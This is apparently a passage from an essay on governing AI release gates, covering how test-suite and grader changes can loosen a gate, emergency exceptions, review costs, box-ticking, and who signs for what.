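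It can be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a gate. A change only tightens a gate if every model that passes the new gate would also have passed the old one. Suppose the new model fails 14 of the 200 scenarios in the housing suite, or 7%, which is over the 5% limit. The developer then adds 200 scenarios and lowers the limit to 4%. If the model handles all the added scenarios, it has 14 failures in 400, or 3.5%, and now passes, even though both changes sound stricter.

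Whether a grader change makes release easier or harder also depends on what the test measures. A grader that starts accepting more correct answers makes release harder on a test of hacking skills but easier on a test of safe advice. A new grader may also have both effects on the same test, if it accepts correct answers that the old one rejected and rejects lucky guesses that the old one accepted.

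When a change might make the gate stricter in some ways and more lenient in others, the developer can require the model to pass both the old gate and the new one until the review ends. Nobody then has to decide at the start whether the change is strict or lenient. In the example with 400 scenarios, the model passes the new gate and fails the old one, so it waits. Meanwhile, known faults in the old suite can keep blocking a good model. A fault that anyone can check, such as a wrong date, should need only a quick review by one person.

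If people can tighten a gate by adding a test in an hour, but removing one takes two weeks, the suite will fill up with hasty tests, and staff may stop taking failures seriously. Each emergency addition should get a full review within, say, 30 days. It should stay in force until that review ends. Otherwise, the launch team could get rid of it by doing nothing.

Waiting to loosen a gate can be dangerous. Suppose the public chatbot has begun to reveal tenants' addresses, and the developer has a corrected model, but a broken grader fails it. It may be best to return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. If no earlier version is safe, a named senior person could approve that one release if someone outside the launch team has confirmed the grader's mistake and if the corrected model does at least as well as the public one on the other safety tests. The exception should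 cover only that model, and the full review should follow.

### Delay, box-ticking and blurred responsibility

The most common objection to such reviews is that they take too long. In the housing example, three people spending ten minutes on each of 60 scenarios would need only 30 hours in total to read them. Arranging the review may take longer, especially if outsiders need contracts and secure accounts. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms and appointing one employee to deal with the assessors. The developer could also sign contracts with several reviewers before it needs them.

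Reviewing every change this way would take too long, so most changes should need only a log entry or one reviewer. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* logged 147 amendments in a single research project. Reviewing them one after another, at two weeks each, would have taken more than five years.

The Frontier Model Forum considers methodology reviews most valuable early, while the designers can still refine the test. Some changes will still come late, and those most need an outside reviewer.

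AI tools can do some of the work, such as searching for duplicate questions. But *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tests for robots and other physical systems, concludes that automation often shifts work instead of removing it. People spend less time writing tests and more time checking them, tracking versions and replacing hidden questions. The survey compares time and money only in general terms, because few of the studies it covers reported hours or budgets.

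A review can also become a form that people fill in without thinking. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark developers could raise their score by meeting only the easy criteria, since all 46 count equally. They reply that the result would still be better than a benchmark that met none. This is a fair defence of a checklist for public benchmarks, but it is weaker for a release gate, where a completed form may persuade a manager to trust a bad test.

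A developer can check its own records for signs of box-ticking. If reviewers have approved all 100 changes they were sent, there may have been no mistakes to find, or the reviewers may not be checking carefully. The developer could find out which by planting a few known faults. Staufer and colleagues also warn that detailed reporting takes time from the evaluation itself, particularly in small organisations. A reviewer with 30 hours should spend most of them reading scenarios and only a few on the form.

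The last objection is that adding reviewers leaves nobody responsible. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety process but can't replace it. The point is correct, although the Forum's members have an interest in keeping control of their releases. An outsider who saw 60 scenarios for a week can't answer for a model the company built. Naming one person to decide solves part of the problem.

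Reviewers can help by signing only for what they checked. In the housing example, the advisers would sign for the 60 scenarios they read, and the engineer would sign for the grader if the engineer had run it. The person making the decision would see that nobody had signed for the other 140 scenarios.
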